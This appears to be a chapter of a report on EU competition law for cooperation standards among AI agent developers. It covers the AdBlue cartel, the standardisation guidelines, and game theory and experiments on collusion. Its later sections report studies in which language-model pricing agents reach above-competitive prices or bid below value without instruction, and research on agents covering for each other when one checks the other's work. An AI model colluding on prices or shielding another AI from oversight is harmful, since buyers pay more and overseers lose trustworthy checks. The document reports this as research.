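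The European case ended in a formal finding of guilt. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Carmakers remove most of them by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust from a separate tank. Injecting more of it can clean the exhaust better, but requires either more frequent refills or a larger tank, which adds weight and takes up space.

Daimler, BMW, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche discussed the technology in regular meetings known as the "circle of five", according to Portolano Cavallo's *For the first time, the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*, a law firm's summary. The European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), the Polish version of its official summary, describes an agreement the companies reached on 25 June 2009 to use small tanks in Europe, with enough AdBlue for 10,000 kilometres.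 They assumed that a car would use 0.8 to 1.0 litres per 1,000 kilometres, so most makers would need a tank of 8 to 10 litres.

These numbers also limited how well a car could clean its exhaust. If a maker wanted to inject 1.5 litres of AdBlue per 1,000 kilometres, a 10-litre tank would be empty after about 6,700 kilometres, and the car would need a 15-litre tank to keep the agreed range. The companies knew that more AdBlue could clean the exhaust beyond the legal standard in some driving conditions, but they signalled to each other that they would not aim to do better than the standard. They also exchanged figures on their models' tank sizes, ranges and expected AdBlue consumption.

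The agreement never fully worked. The carmakers sold cars with much larger tanks than they had discussed, and at a meeting on 1 October 2014 they accepted that they would not settle on a uniform size. The Commission treated that meeting as the end of an infringement that had lasted more than five years.

### A cartel without a price

The European Commission found a restriction by object even though the carmakers had coordinated only on technical matters and had not discussed prices, costs or quantities. Article 101 prohibits limits on "technical development" as well as price fixing. The Commission reasoned that the carmakers had removed the uncertainty about whether any of them would clean exhaust gases better than the law required. That uncertainty gives each carmaker a reason to improve its own cars, since a rival might sell a cleaner one.

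The carmakers argued that the topics of these meetings were unrelated to competition. Portolano Cavallo reports that the Commission rejected this argument because carmakers advertise their environmental performance and because the companies had said in their own documents that customers cared about refilling.

Rebstock's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, written for BMW, gives a more sympathetic account. It says the talks were meant to create a convenient network of AdBlue pumps, were not secret and did not influence BMW's products. BMW had even put two tanks in most of its cars. This may well be true, but it was no defence to a restriction by object. BMW accepted its fine for what it called "excessive transparency".

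The fines came to €875 million, of which Volkswagen and its subsidiaries owed €502 million and BMW €373 million. The Commission took 16% of each company's 2013 sales of new diesel cars with the system, multiplied that by 5.27 years and added another 16% of those sales as a deterrent, which made the starting amount slightly more than a full year of those sales. It then took off 20% because it had never before fined a cartel solely for limiting technical development, so later offenders are unlikely to get the same discount.

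Daimler avoided its entire fine, about €727 million, because it had reported the cartel in December 2015. Volkswagen came forward seven months later and had its fine cut by 45%. All the companies settled in return for a further 10% reduction, so no EU court has tested the Commission's reasoning. The case was separate from the scandal over software that cheated emissions tests, and the Commission did not examine whether the cars met the legal standards.

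### What the same engineers were allowed to agree

On the day of the decision, the European Commission's competition department sent a letter, *Case AT.40178* (2021), listing joint work from the rest of the project that it saw no reason to investigate further.

| Joint work | The department's reasoning |
|---|---|
| One shape of filler neck | Drivers can use any bottle or pump, and the neck has no apparent effect on cleaning. |
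| A software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each maker sets the dosing data for its own models. |
| Specification sheets for parts | The sheets set minimum quality, and each maker may demand more. |
| Quality standards for AdBlue | Producers can sell one liquid that suits every car with the system. |
| A focus on liquid systems | Each maker may still develop and sell other technologies. |
| Warnings to refill the tank | Buyers do not appear to choose a car by its refill warning. |
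| Plans for a refill network | Makers may pool demand data if it is anonymous and combined. |
| A common position on new laws | Makers may use it to influence legislation but not to coordinate in the market. |

The same companies discussed both the filler neck and the tank, which were parts of the same system. A common filler neck helps drivers and doesn't limit how well each carmaker can clean its exhaust, but a common tank size makes it harder for any carmaker to clean exhaust better than the others.

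The software was harder to judge. Rebstock wrote that in 2019 the Commission had accused the carmakers of jointly developing software to restrict dosing. Two years later the Commission dropped that charge, and the department cleared the platform because each maker filled in its own dosing data. The Commission also dropped a charge about particle filters for petrol cars, for lack of evidence. BMW was able to release about €1 billion of the €1.4 billion it had set aside for a possible fine. The Commission needed two years to decide which cooperation was allowed, so an engineer in the meeting could easily have got it wrong. The letter carries less weight than a decision because it gives only the department's views.

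### The California investigation

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW announced a voluntary deal with California to cut the average greenhouse gas emissions of their new cars by about 3.7% a year for model years 2022 to 2026. The Trump administration was planning to freeze the federal standards, and President Trump publicly criticised the companies. In late August the Justice Department's antitrust division began investigating whether the four had broken competition law by agreeing on the targets with each other. It closed the investigation in February 2020 without taking action.

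Critics of antitrust enforcement against public-interest agreements often cite the episode as an example of overreach. Their best evidence is the testimony of John Elias, a career lawyer in the division, who told a House committee in June 2020 that its leaders had ordered the investigation the day after the president's tweets. Makan Delrahim, who led the division, had defended the inquiry, arguing that good intentions do not excuse an agreement between competitors.

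Delrahim's legal point was correct, but the factual case was weak. If each company had made its own promise to California, there would have been no agreement among competitors unless the four also had an understanding with each other. Even then, the targets were minimums that any of them could have exceeded. The German carmakers had done nearly the opposite by signalling that they would not go beyond the legal requirement.

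A company that receives a demand for documents in an antitrust investigation has to pay lawyers and worry about treble damages, whatever the outcome. The four carmakers faced this for several months over a promise to pollute less, and other firms could reasonably have concluded that joint promises were not worth the trouble.

### Floors and ceilings

The California targets were a floor, a minimum that every product must meet, whereas the AdBlue tank limits were a ceiling, a level that no product may exceed. Firms can still win customers by exceeding a floor, but a ceiling prevents them from doing better, so customers lose the best product that a firm could have made.

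A shared date can be a floor or a ceiling. If carmakers agree to install a device by 1963, the date is a floor, because a company that is ready in 1960 can go ahead, but if they agree not to install it before 1963, the date is a ceiling. A minimum can also become a ceiling if the firms tell each other they will stop there, as the German carmakers did with the legal standard.

Minimum standards carry less antitrust risk than maximum standards, but they are not automatically lawful. A high minimum can raise costs and take cheap products off the market, including products some buyers would have preferred. It can also exclude a small firm that cannot afford to comply.

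It can also be hard to tell whether a rule is a floor or a ceiling. Suppose developers agree that no agent may spend more than $500 without asking its user. This rule sets a floor on caution but also a ceiling on independence. A developer may still sell an agent that asks before every purchase, but none may sell one that buys a $900 sofa unprompted, which some users would want. The developers would therefore have to justify the limit by the harm it prevents, such as expensive mistakes that users cannot reverse.

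### Testing the timing rule

The timing rule in the six-rule example is a ceiling because it keeps any agent that goes beyond the standard off the market until an agreed date. Until then, a developer whose agent can already order bike parts and hire a mechanic can offer its users only an agent that finds finished bikes.

The AdBlue decision makes this rule very hard to defend in Europe, because the rule limits technical development and concerns a feature that could win customers. It would not help the developers that they had never discussed prices. Nor would it help if one broke the rule and shipped early, since the carmakers paid fines even though they built larger tanks than they had agreed. Each developer would also know that either of the others could escape a fine by reporting the agreement first.

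An American court would have less precedent to rely on, because the smog case ended without a ruling on the merits. It could treat the rule as an agreement to limit output and hold it per se illegal. The developers would answer that the date is ancillary to a useful standard and ask the court to apply the rule of reason. That argument would be difficult because the rest of the standard works without the date, since agents can exchange messages and keep promises even if one of them can also hire a mechanic.

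An agreed date might be justified if new agents used messages that older agents could not read, because sellers would need time to update their systems, much as drivers needed pumps that fitted their cars. But the developers could limit the agreed date to the new message format. A developer that was ready sooner could release its agent at once, as long as the agent still understood the old format.

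Safety is a more serious justification. An agent that hires mechanics might sometimes pay the wrong person, and each developer might fear losing sales if it stopped to fix the problem while the others went ahead. The developers could agree on a minimum standard, such as fewer than one in 10,000 payments misdirected in a trial, and release each agent as soon as it passed. The timing rule is a poor way to make agents safe, because it holds back safe agents until the agreed date and allows unsafe ones after it. Some dangers may not be testable, which is one reason the alleged agreement to slow AI development, the subject of a 2026 lawsuit, is a harder case.

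Users who sued over the timing rule would have one advantage over the states in the smog litigation. If the better agent would have found them a cheaper bike, their loss is economic. They would still struggle to prove how much they lost, since nobody can say exactly what they would have saved with a product that was not on sale.

Deleting the rule from the standard would not be enough if the developers kept telling each other their release plans. BMW's "excessive transparency" concerned tank sizes and ranges, and a launch date is at least as sensitive. The engineers don't need to reveal what else an agent will do or when it will ship to discuss which messages it must be able to read. Each developer should set its own release date and tell the other two only when it tells the public.

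## The EU guidelines on standardisation agreements

Firms in the EU have to judge for themselves whether a joint standard is lawful. Their main help is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023), which deal with cooperation between competitors in general and with standards in Chapter 7. Under the chapter's safe harbour, a standard that meets four conditions will generally not restrict competition, so the firms do not have to prove that its benefits outweigh its harms.

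Chapter 7 of the guidelines covers most of what agent developers might write together. Paragraph 436 defines standards as technical or quality requirements for products, services and methods, and includes the terms for obtaining a quality mark. A standard doesn't have to come from a formal standards body, because an agreement between independent companies also counts.

Under paragraph 438, a standard can affect up to four markets. For agents, these would be the markets for the agents themselves, for the technology built into the standard, for the writing of standards, and for testing and certification. A message format might harm the market for testing without harming the market for agents, for example if only one laboratory were allowed to check compliance.

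### Agreements that cannot use the safe harbour

The safe harbour does not protect restrictions by object, such as the carmakers' AdBlue agreement. Paragraph 446 gives the example of a manufacturers' association that sets a standard and pressures others not to sell products that don't comply. Another is established producers colluding to keep a new technology out of an existing standard. In the pre-insulated pipes cartel, the producers used technical norms to delay a technology that would have lowered prices. Paragraph 447 also covers firms that use talks about patent licences to disguise price fixing.

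Some standards don't need a safe harbour because, under paragraph 448, a standard cannot have restrictive effects if nobody involved has market power. Three startups with 2% of the market between them can write a message format in private without much concern, unless it is a cover for a more serious infringement. The safe harbour's conditions matter most to developers whose standard may succeed.

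### Who may take part, and what outsiders may know

Paragraph 452 requires a standards body to let all competitors in the affected markets take part in choosing the standard. This includes the preparatory groups, where engineers often settle the main questions before the formal vote. The body must also have objective and non-discriminatory procedures for allocating votes and, where relevant, objective criteria for choosing between technologies.

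In 1986, the Commission found that the X/Open Group, a closed group of computer makers developing common software standards, restricted competition even though it planned to publish the standards. Outsiders could not influence the standards and missed the know-how that members gained by developing them. Members could also start building products before a standard was adopted, while outsiders had to wait. A head start of a few months could matter even more to an agent developer than it did to a computer maker in the 1980s.

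The Commission nevertheless exempted the X/Open Group under Article 101(3). It accepted that the work would become unmanageable if every willing company had a right to join, and it gave weight to the group's promise to release its results quickly.

According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new horizontal guidelines*, a law firm's summary, the 2023 revision gave standards bodies more flexibility to restrict participation. Paragraph 470 describes three situations in which a restriction may do no harm:

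- Several standards and standards bodies compete with each other.
- The members could not have adopted the standard, or probably would not have, without limiting who took part.
- The restriction is temporary and meant to speed up the work, and all competitors can get involved at major milestones.

A group in one of these situations is still outside the safe harbour, but it has a good argument that its standard does not restrict competition. Under paragraph 471, a closed group can also reduce the harm by keeping outsiders informed and consulting them. A body may also require its members to be competent. In a 2009 case about the societies that inspect and classify ships, the Commission accepted membership criteria that admitted only technically competent societies, because they did not exclude any competent society that wanted to join.

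Open membership does not guarantee a fair vote. A standards body could comply fully with paragraph 452 and still have one side pack its meeting with supporters, as happened to the NFPA in Boston.

The second condition is a transparent procedure. Under paragraph 453, outsiders must be able to find out about planned, current and finished work in good time at each stage. A startup that has never heard of a draft can't use its right to take part by objecting to it. The transparency requirement covers the standard, not the members' businesses. The body should publish its drafts and meeting dates, but according to paragraph 442, exchanging sensitive information during the work can reduce price competition or help firms limit production.

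### Freedom to ignore the standard

The third condition is that neither members nor outsiders have to comply with the standard. According to paragraph 464, a duty to make only compliant products significantly increases the risk of harm, and in some circumstances could be a restriction by object.

The Commission's example is an old decision about video recorders. Philips had licensed its VCR system to other manufacturers on condition that they make and distribute only recorders and cassettes that conformed to it. This kept them from selling other systems, some of which might have been better. The Commission accepted that cassettes should work in every maker's machines, but the firms could have achieved this by promising only to follow the VCR standard whenever they made VCR equipment.

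Developers can agree that any agent bearing the standard's mark will follow the standard, as long as each remains free to sell agents without the mark. The European Commission gives a similar example of electronics makers with large market shares that develop a successor to the DVD. Their agreement is unlikely to restrict competition if participation is open and they can still make other products, but it probably would if they agreed not to make other products.

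The Guidelines list exceptions for participation but none here. The only qualification is in paragraph 464, under which a standard is less likely to cause concern if it covers minor features of the product. A rule on how agents write dates would cover a minor feature, but a rule on how they bargain would not.

### Access on fair terms

The fourth condition is effective access to the standard on FRAND terms. Everyone must be able to obtain the specification and a licence to any patent needed to follow it. The main danger is "hold-up", in which a patent owner waits until an industry depends on the standard and then refuses a licence or charges an excessive fee.

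Paragraph 456 therefore requires participants who want their patented technology in the standard to make an irrevocable written promise, before the standard is adopted, to license it on FRAND terms. The promise must bind anyone who later buys the patent. An owner may exclude a particular technology, but only at an early stage, while the other participants can still choose an alternative.

Under paragraph 457, participants should also disclose in good faith which of their patents the standard may need. This guards against a "patent ambush", in which a participant hides a patent until the others are committed. The Commission cites its 2009 decision on the memory chip designer Rambus. The duty is fairly light, because participants don't have to search all their patents against the draft. If a patent application is still unpublished, they can simply declare that they probably have rights over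 a certain technology.

A fee is reasonable if it bears a reasonable relation to the economic value of the patent. One way to estimate that value is to compare the patented technology with the next best alternative available before the standard was adopted. Suppose two methods of signing an agent's messages worked about equally well, and the second would have cost €0.10 per agent. If the owner of the first demands €2 per agent once every agent uses it, most of that fee reflects the difficulty of switching. The standards body doesn't have to check members' fees, and disputes can go to a court or an arbitrator.

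The guidelines are more flexible about disclosure than about access. A standards body that licenses its standards royalty-free does not need a disclosure rule. The European Commission also approves of a hypothetical body with no disclosure rule in an industry where patents cover every available technology. Its members have all promised FRAND licences, and disclosure would not help them find a cheaper option. AI developers could avoid most of these problems by licensing their patents royalty-free for use in the standard, which also counts as FRAND.

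### Standards that miss a condition

Under paragraph 450, a standard that fails to meet one or all of the conditions is not presumed unlawful, but the developers then have to work out whether it is likely to harm competition.

Market share is important in that analysis, but the chapter sets no threshold. A group that writes a new standard often can't tell how many firms will adopt it, so paragraph 472 allows the group's own market shares as an estimate. Three developers whose agents handle 80% of purchases made through agents should expect close attention. But a high share doesn't prove harm, because a standard is often more useful when more of the industry follows it.

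Competition from other standards can matter more than market share. If an excluded developer can join a rival protocol that reaches the same shops, a closed standard may do little damage. Under paragraph 465, restricted access may likewise be harmless if products that don't use the standard compete effectively with those that do. This argument weakens as one standard displaces the others, so developers should repeat the analysis as their standard spreads. Clear discrimination can also restrict competition. Paragraph 473 gives the example of a body that excludes companies that develop technology but don't sell the finished product, and so may lose the best technology.

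If the standard restricts competition, the developers can still justify it under the four conditions of Article 101(3). Consumer benefit would be easier to show than indispensability, because under paragraph 485 consumers are presumed to gain from standards that make products work together. Under paragraph 482, a standard should generally cover no more than its aim requires, and under paragraph 483, an industry-wide duty to follow it is in principle not indispensable. An exclusive right to test compliance also needs special justification, such as the need to recover large start-up costs, and should last only for a certain period.

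One footnote in the guidelines is directly relevant to the certification rule. It concerns a Dutch certification scheme for crane hire that barred certified firms from using uncertified ones as subcontractors. The Commission said in its 1995 decision that such a ban might be harmless if the scheme was completely open, independent and transparent, and accepted equivalent guarantees from other schemes. The Dutch scheme failed this test. The three developers' rule would also fail, because they run the scheme themselves and recognise only their own certificates.

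### Could a safety standard use the rules for sustainability?

The Guidelines have a separate safe harbour, in Chapter 9, for standards that pursue sustainability, such as a limit on plastic packaging. Czapracka, Harjula and colleagues (2023), in *The New EU Horizontal Cooperation Antitrust Rules*, list its six conditions:

1. The procedure is transparent and open to all interested competitors.
2. Firms that don't want to take part have no obligation to comply.
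3. Participants may bind themselves to the standard but remain free to do better.
4. Participants exchange only the sensitive information that the standard needs.
5. Outsiders have effective and non-discriminatory access to the result, so that they can adopt it later.
6. The standard does not lead to a significant increase in price or reduction in quality, or the participants have no more than 20% of any affected market.

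The third condition is more generous than anything in Chapter 7. It lets competitors make a standard compulsory for themselves if each remains free to exceed it. It allows this because a firm that uses less plastic may have higher costs than its rivals, and may not act until they do. A developer whose agent pauses to check each payment faces a similar problem if users prefer a faster agent.

AI safety does not fit easily into the sustainability chapter. In the Guidelines, sustainability covers social aims such as human rights as well as environmental ones. A developer might argue that it also covers protecting people from fraudulent agents, though the Commission has not said so. Colangelo (2024), in *The EU Commission's Guidelines on Horizontal Cooperation Agreements*, places the chapter within a larger debate about whether competition law should serve non-economic aims at all, and a safety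 exception would add to that debate.

Developers may not need to stretch the definition. Chapter 7 already counts safety among the benefits of ordinary standards, so a voluntary safety standard can use the ordinary safe harbour. The sustainability rules would help only with a compulsory standard. Suppose the three developers agree to a binding rule that fewer than one in 10,000 payments may be misdirected. Together they hold far more than 20% of the market, so they would have to show that the rule does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. They should be able to show this if the extra checks cost a cent per purchase. It would be harder to show for a compulsory $500 limit on unapproved spending.

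Without a safe harbour, whether an agreement is allowed would depend on who benefits. A&O Shearman's *Revised EU rules on horizontal cooperation agreements* notes that the Commission wants clear evidence that consumers benefit from a sustainability agreement. A user whose agent stops paying the wrong people clearly gets a better product. Benefits to people who never use an agent, such as someone whose bank account a badly designed agent might empty, are harder to count. Under the Guidelines, wider benefits to society count if the people who enjoy them largely overlap with the consumers in the affected market. This is a serious limit for AI safety, since many of the feared harms would fall on people outside that market.

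### The format and promise rules in two settings

The same rule can be safe in one body and risky in another. Suppose an open body and a closed group of three leading developers each adopt the format rule and the promise rule.

| Condition | Open body | Closed group |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Any agent developer may join and vote. | Only the three developers vote. |
| Transparency | The body publishes drafts and meeting dates. | Outsiders see only the finished text. |
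| No obligation | Members may also sell agents that ignore the standard. | Members must follow it in every agent. |
| Access | Anyone may use the standard free of charge. | The developers decide case by case who gets a patent licence. |

The format rule easily meets all four conditions in the open body, and it would still meet them if nearly every agent came to use the format.

The closed group's format rule meets none of the conditions, so the developers must examine its effects. They have 80% of the market, so refusing the startup a patent licence could do real damage by leaving its agent unable to read most offers. The duty to use only this format also resembles the one in the Philips decision. The developers could answer that three companies can finish in three months what would take an open body two years. This may justify a private first draft, but not a permanently closed group or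 case-by-case licences. They could keep nearly all the benefit by publishing the draft, opening the later stages to everyone and promising free licences. Each developer should also be free to support a second format.

The promise rule needs more care, even in the open body. As a voluntary mark showing users that an agent keeps its word, it is a quality requirement like any other. But it must not prevent agents from offering flexible deals. One seller may want a firm commitment for Friday, while another may attract buyers by letting them cancel until Thursday night. The rule should therefore require an agent to do what it signed, including respecting any right to cancel, and leave the content of the deal to the parties. EU consumer law is consistent with this, since it generally gives people 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase from a business. If the body wrote the cancellation terms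 itself, it would also have to consider Chapter 8, which covers standard terms of sale and warns that they can limit product choice.

The closed group could use the promise rule to exclude competitors without appearing to. Suppose the group recognises a commitment only if the agent signs it with a method the three developers use. The startup's agent instead puts a deposit in escrow, which protects the other party equally well. The European Commission gives a closely similar example, in which a safety standard's specifications shut out a newcomer's equivalent product for no objective reason. It considers such a standard likely to restrict competition and unlikely to qualify for an exemption. The three developers could avoid the problem by stating the result they want, such as a guarantee that the other party gets paid, and accepting any method that achieves it.

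The record rule supports the promise rule by letting agents find out who has broken promises. The Guidelines give the example of online platforms that tell each other about sellers of counterfeit goods. The Commission does not treat this as a restriction by object, because the aim is to stop the sales and the information is unlikely to be commercially sensitive. A record that identifies the agent and the broken promise would be similar. If it also included prices and customers, the developers would be sharing much more than they need to.

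### What the Guidelines bind, and how to ask for advice

The Commission can't depart from the Guidelines in a particular case without giving good reasons, but they don't bind the EU courts, national courts or national competition authorities. A developer that relies on the safe harbour is therefore unlikely to face a Commission fine, but a competitor could still sue it in a German court, for example, and the judge could read Article 101 differently. The Commission also warns against applying the Guidelines mechanically.

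EU law protects some other types of cooperation more firmly than standardisation. Clifford Chance's *New EU and UK competition regimes for horizontal cooperation arrangements* (2023) explains that the EU has block exemptions for joint research and for specialisation agreements. These regulations exempt agreements below certain market shares that contain no "hardcore" restrictions, and courts must apply them. Standardisation agreements have no block exemption of their own.

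A developer that is still unsure can ask the Commission for a guidance letter under a 2022 notice. The question must be new or unresolved and concern a real plan, and the Commission chooses which requests to answer. A letter does not bind courts, but the Commission will not normally fine a firm that followed it in good faith and described the facts correctly. In July 2025 the Commission published letters about port operators that wanted to buy electric equipment together and about carmakers that wanted to negotiate patent licences jointly.

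There is no public record of an AI developer asking for such a letter. An agent cooperation standard would seem a good candidate, because the legal questions are new and the standard could affect a large market. But a developer that asks gives the Commission a full description of its plan, and the Commission remains free to investigate it. That risk is small for a developer with a modest format rule, but one with a timing rule would probably prefer not to ask.

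The United Kingdom has applied its competition law separately since it left the EU, but its guidance on ordinary standards is broadly similar to the EU's. The Competition and Markets Authority is more generous about climate agreements, for which it counts benefits to all UK consumers and not only to buyers of the product. It also invites firms to discuss environmental agreements with it informally and does not expect to fine those that follow its advice, but neither concession covers AI safety.

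### Ribera and von der Leyen on AI risk

Teresa Ribera, the head of EU competition policy, spoke at a conference at Fordham University in New York on 17 September 2026. She argued that competition between AI companies can itself reduce risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. In an extract in the European Commission's *Newsroom*, she called antitrust enforcement "our first line of defence" in keeping markets open. She added that enforcement can come too late in digital markets, so the EU also needs rules that apply in advance. One of her priorities has been to stop large technology companies from using their existing dominance to win in AI.

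Three days earlier, in Madrid, Ribera had defended AI regulation as a way to find problems quickly and warned about the concentration of economic power, laSexta's *Teresa Ribera defiende regular la inteligencia artificial en la UE* (2026) reported. She also said the EU should keep its rules for AI and large technology companies even if they cause conflict with other countries, according to RTP's *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA* (2026).

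Her position fits well with an open standard that helps small developers compete, but less well with one set by a closed group of market leaders, even if their safety aims are sincere.

The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, sounded more receptive to joint restraint when she announced on 16 September that the EU would bring AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could help them "pace the frontier" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). Her invitation does not suspend Article 101, so companies that agreed among themselves on release dates at such a meeting could still be liable unless a law had required them to do so. A senior American official at the New York conference was more cautious, and said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

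## How a cooperation rule can raise prices: a worked game and the experiments

The pricing rule in the six-rule example prevents an agent from undercutting an offer that another certified agent has matched, but it doesn't set a price. Whether it would make buyers pay more is an economic question, and game theorists have studied a similar rule in which programs read each other's code before they act.

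### Two sellers who meet once

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them $4 a unit. Each can charge $10 or $8. A hundred buyers each buy one unit from the cheaper seller, and they split evenly if the prices are the same.

| | Seller B charges $10 | Seller B charges $8 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller A charges $10 | Each earns $300. | A earns nothing and B earns $400. |
| Seller A charges $8 | A earns $400 and B earns nothing. | Each earns $200. |

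If B charges $10, A earns $400 by charging $8 and $300 by charging $10. If B charges $8, A earns $200 by charging $8 and nothing by charging $10. A therefore earns more by charging $8 whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with $200 each, although each would earn $300 if both charged $10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and here the buyers benefit from it. Talking beforehand would not help the sellers, because each would gain by breaking a promise to charge $10.

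In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a computer program instead of choosing an action directly, and the programs can read each other before they act. His solution relies on each program being able to compare the other's text with its own. For the two sellers, each program would charge $10 if the other program is identical to it and $8 otherwise.

If both sellers submit this program, each charges $10 and earns $300. If B submits a different program, such as one that always charges $8, A's program detects the difference and charges $8 too, so B earns $200. No other program would earn B more than $200, because A charges $8 against any program that differs from its own. Neither seller can gain by changing its program alone, and Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

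The buyers now pay $1,000 in total instead of $800. The sellers gain the $200 that the buyers lose, because everyone in this example still buys. In a real market, some people would not buy at $10, and nobody would gain what they lose.

Two programs that always charge $8 are also in equilibrium, so the sellers still have to settle on the pair that gives them higher profits. They could also settle on an unequal split. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff, which here is $200. For example, one seller could always charge $10 while the other undercuts it a quarter of the time. They would earn $225 and $325 on average, and the first seller would accept this because it would get only $200 if it abandoned the arrangement.

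Programs that read each other also remove the usual difficulty of colluding in a larger group. Suppose five sellers share the 100 buyers and meet every day. Each earns $120 a day if they all charge $10, and $80 if they all charge $8. A seller that undercuts the others earns $400 for one day, which is $280 more than before, and then loses $40 a day in a price war. The war has to last seven days to wipe out the gain, whereas with two sellers a single day is enough. But if the programs read each other before setting a price, the other four charge $8 at once, and the undercutter earns $80 at most.

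### The same program on a crowded booking site

Now suppose two agents from different developers use the same booking site, which slows down under heavy traffic. Each agent can send requests at a moderate or a heavy rate. If both send moderately, each completes 300 bookings a day. If both send heavily, each completes 200. If only one sends heavily, it completes 400 and crowds the other out.

The numbers are the same as in the sellers' table, and the same program works here: send moderately if the other program is the same as mine, otherwise send heavily. Each agent then completes 300 bookings, and the total rises from 400 to 600, which benefits both the users and the site. In Tennenholtz's own example, which was also harmless, two programmers decide whether to let each other use spare disk space.

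The proof is the same in both cases because it covers only the players' earnings. The buyers who pay $200 more are not players, so neither the program nor the proof includes their loss. A developer cannot tell good cooperation from collusion by looking at how the agents cooperate, and has to check who else is affected.

Researchers use the prisoner's dilemma to study both useful cooperation and collusion. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) treat cooperation in the game as collusion, because they worry about AI agents covering for each other when one is supposed to check the other's work. In their simulations, agents cooperated more when they knew more about each other, so the researchers conclude that designers should control how much agents can find out. Someone designing a booking site who wants agents to cooperate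 could use the same result to argue for more openness.

### What a common standard adds

The "same program" test is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs with the same purpose will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Rival developers do not write identical code, so their agents would fail this test. A common standard lets the agents cooperate anyway, because each only has to check that the other is certified to follow the same rule.

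Theorists have also found programs that can cooperate without having identical code. One kind searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes another kind, which cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. Suppose both sellers use this second kind, with the probability set at 5%. Each simulation may start another inside it, but eventually one cooperates outright and the chain ends, so both sellers charge $10. A seller that always charged $8 against this program would earn $210 on average, less than the $300 from cooperating.

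Language models can already judge code of this sort fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right up to 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers had replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings.

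Shops have long used a cruder commitment, the promise to match competitors' prices. According to *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, if all sellers make this promise, each does best by charging the monopoly price. Suppose A and B both make it. If one cuts its price to $8, the other immediately matches it, and the seller that made the cut earns $200 instead of $300, so neither has a reason to offer a discount, even though the promise sounds like a favour to customers.

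### Algorithms that learned to collude

Real sellers compete repeatedly, so their agents may reach high prices without reading each other's code. The classic experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). It used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program tries actions at random and gradually favours those that have earned high rewards. In each of 1,000 separate sessions, two programs repeatedly chose among 15 prices. The programs could not communicate and had not been instructed to collude.

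The two programs' profits averaged 85% on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is a monopolist's profit. Three sellers reached 64% and four reached 56%. Prices stayed high because the programs had learned to punish undercutting. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in the next round, and both prices then climbed back, mostly within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases.

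The experiment's main weakness was that the programs learned slowly, taking about 850,000 rounds with typical settings to settle into stable behavior. At one price change per minute, that would take a shop more than a year and a half, although prices began to rise much earlier.

Calvano and colleagues also mention an older theoretical claim that pricing algorithms will inevitably collude if each can periodically read the others, but they doubt its practical relevance. The assumption that algorithms can read each other would be more realistic under a standard that let every seller's agent learn how the others respond to a price cut.

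### Language models that set prices

A language model can set prices above the competitive level without a long training period in each market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, and both led to prices above the competitive level. The first prompt stressed profitability, and the sellers earned close to monopoly profits. Prices were lower under the second, which reminded the agents that a lower price usually sells more.

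The agents' written plans suggested that they were trying to avoid a price war. To test this, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. Prices rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. When the researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92.

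Agents can also collude as buyers. Fish and colleagues found that one prompt led both agents in two-bidder auctions to bid well below what the item was worth to them, at the seller's expense. A standard for buying agents therefore needs the same scrutiny as one for selling agents.

Differences between the sellers matter a great deal. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar market with agents that used the open model DeepSeek-R1. A "patient" agent had instructions to maximise long-term profit.

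| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| A patient agent and a short-sighted one | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program also kept prices near the competitive level, because the Q-learning program could not interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate. A difference in size between two language models had almost no effect on the final price. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. To keep prices competitive, sellers therefore need different goals, methods or information as well as different models.

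### Agents that can talk, delegate or sign contracts

Agents under a shared standard would be able to message each other as well as watch each other's prices. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five selling agents could message each other while they traded with five buying agents for 30 rounds. The competitive price was $90. The average price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference could be chance. Sellers who could message each other tried to coordinate much more often but made less total profit, probably because their high asking prices lost them sales.

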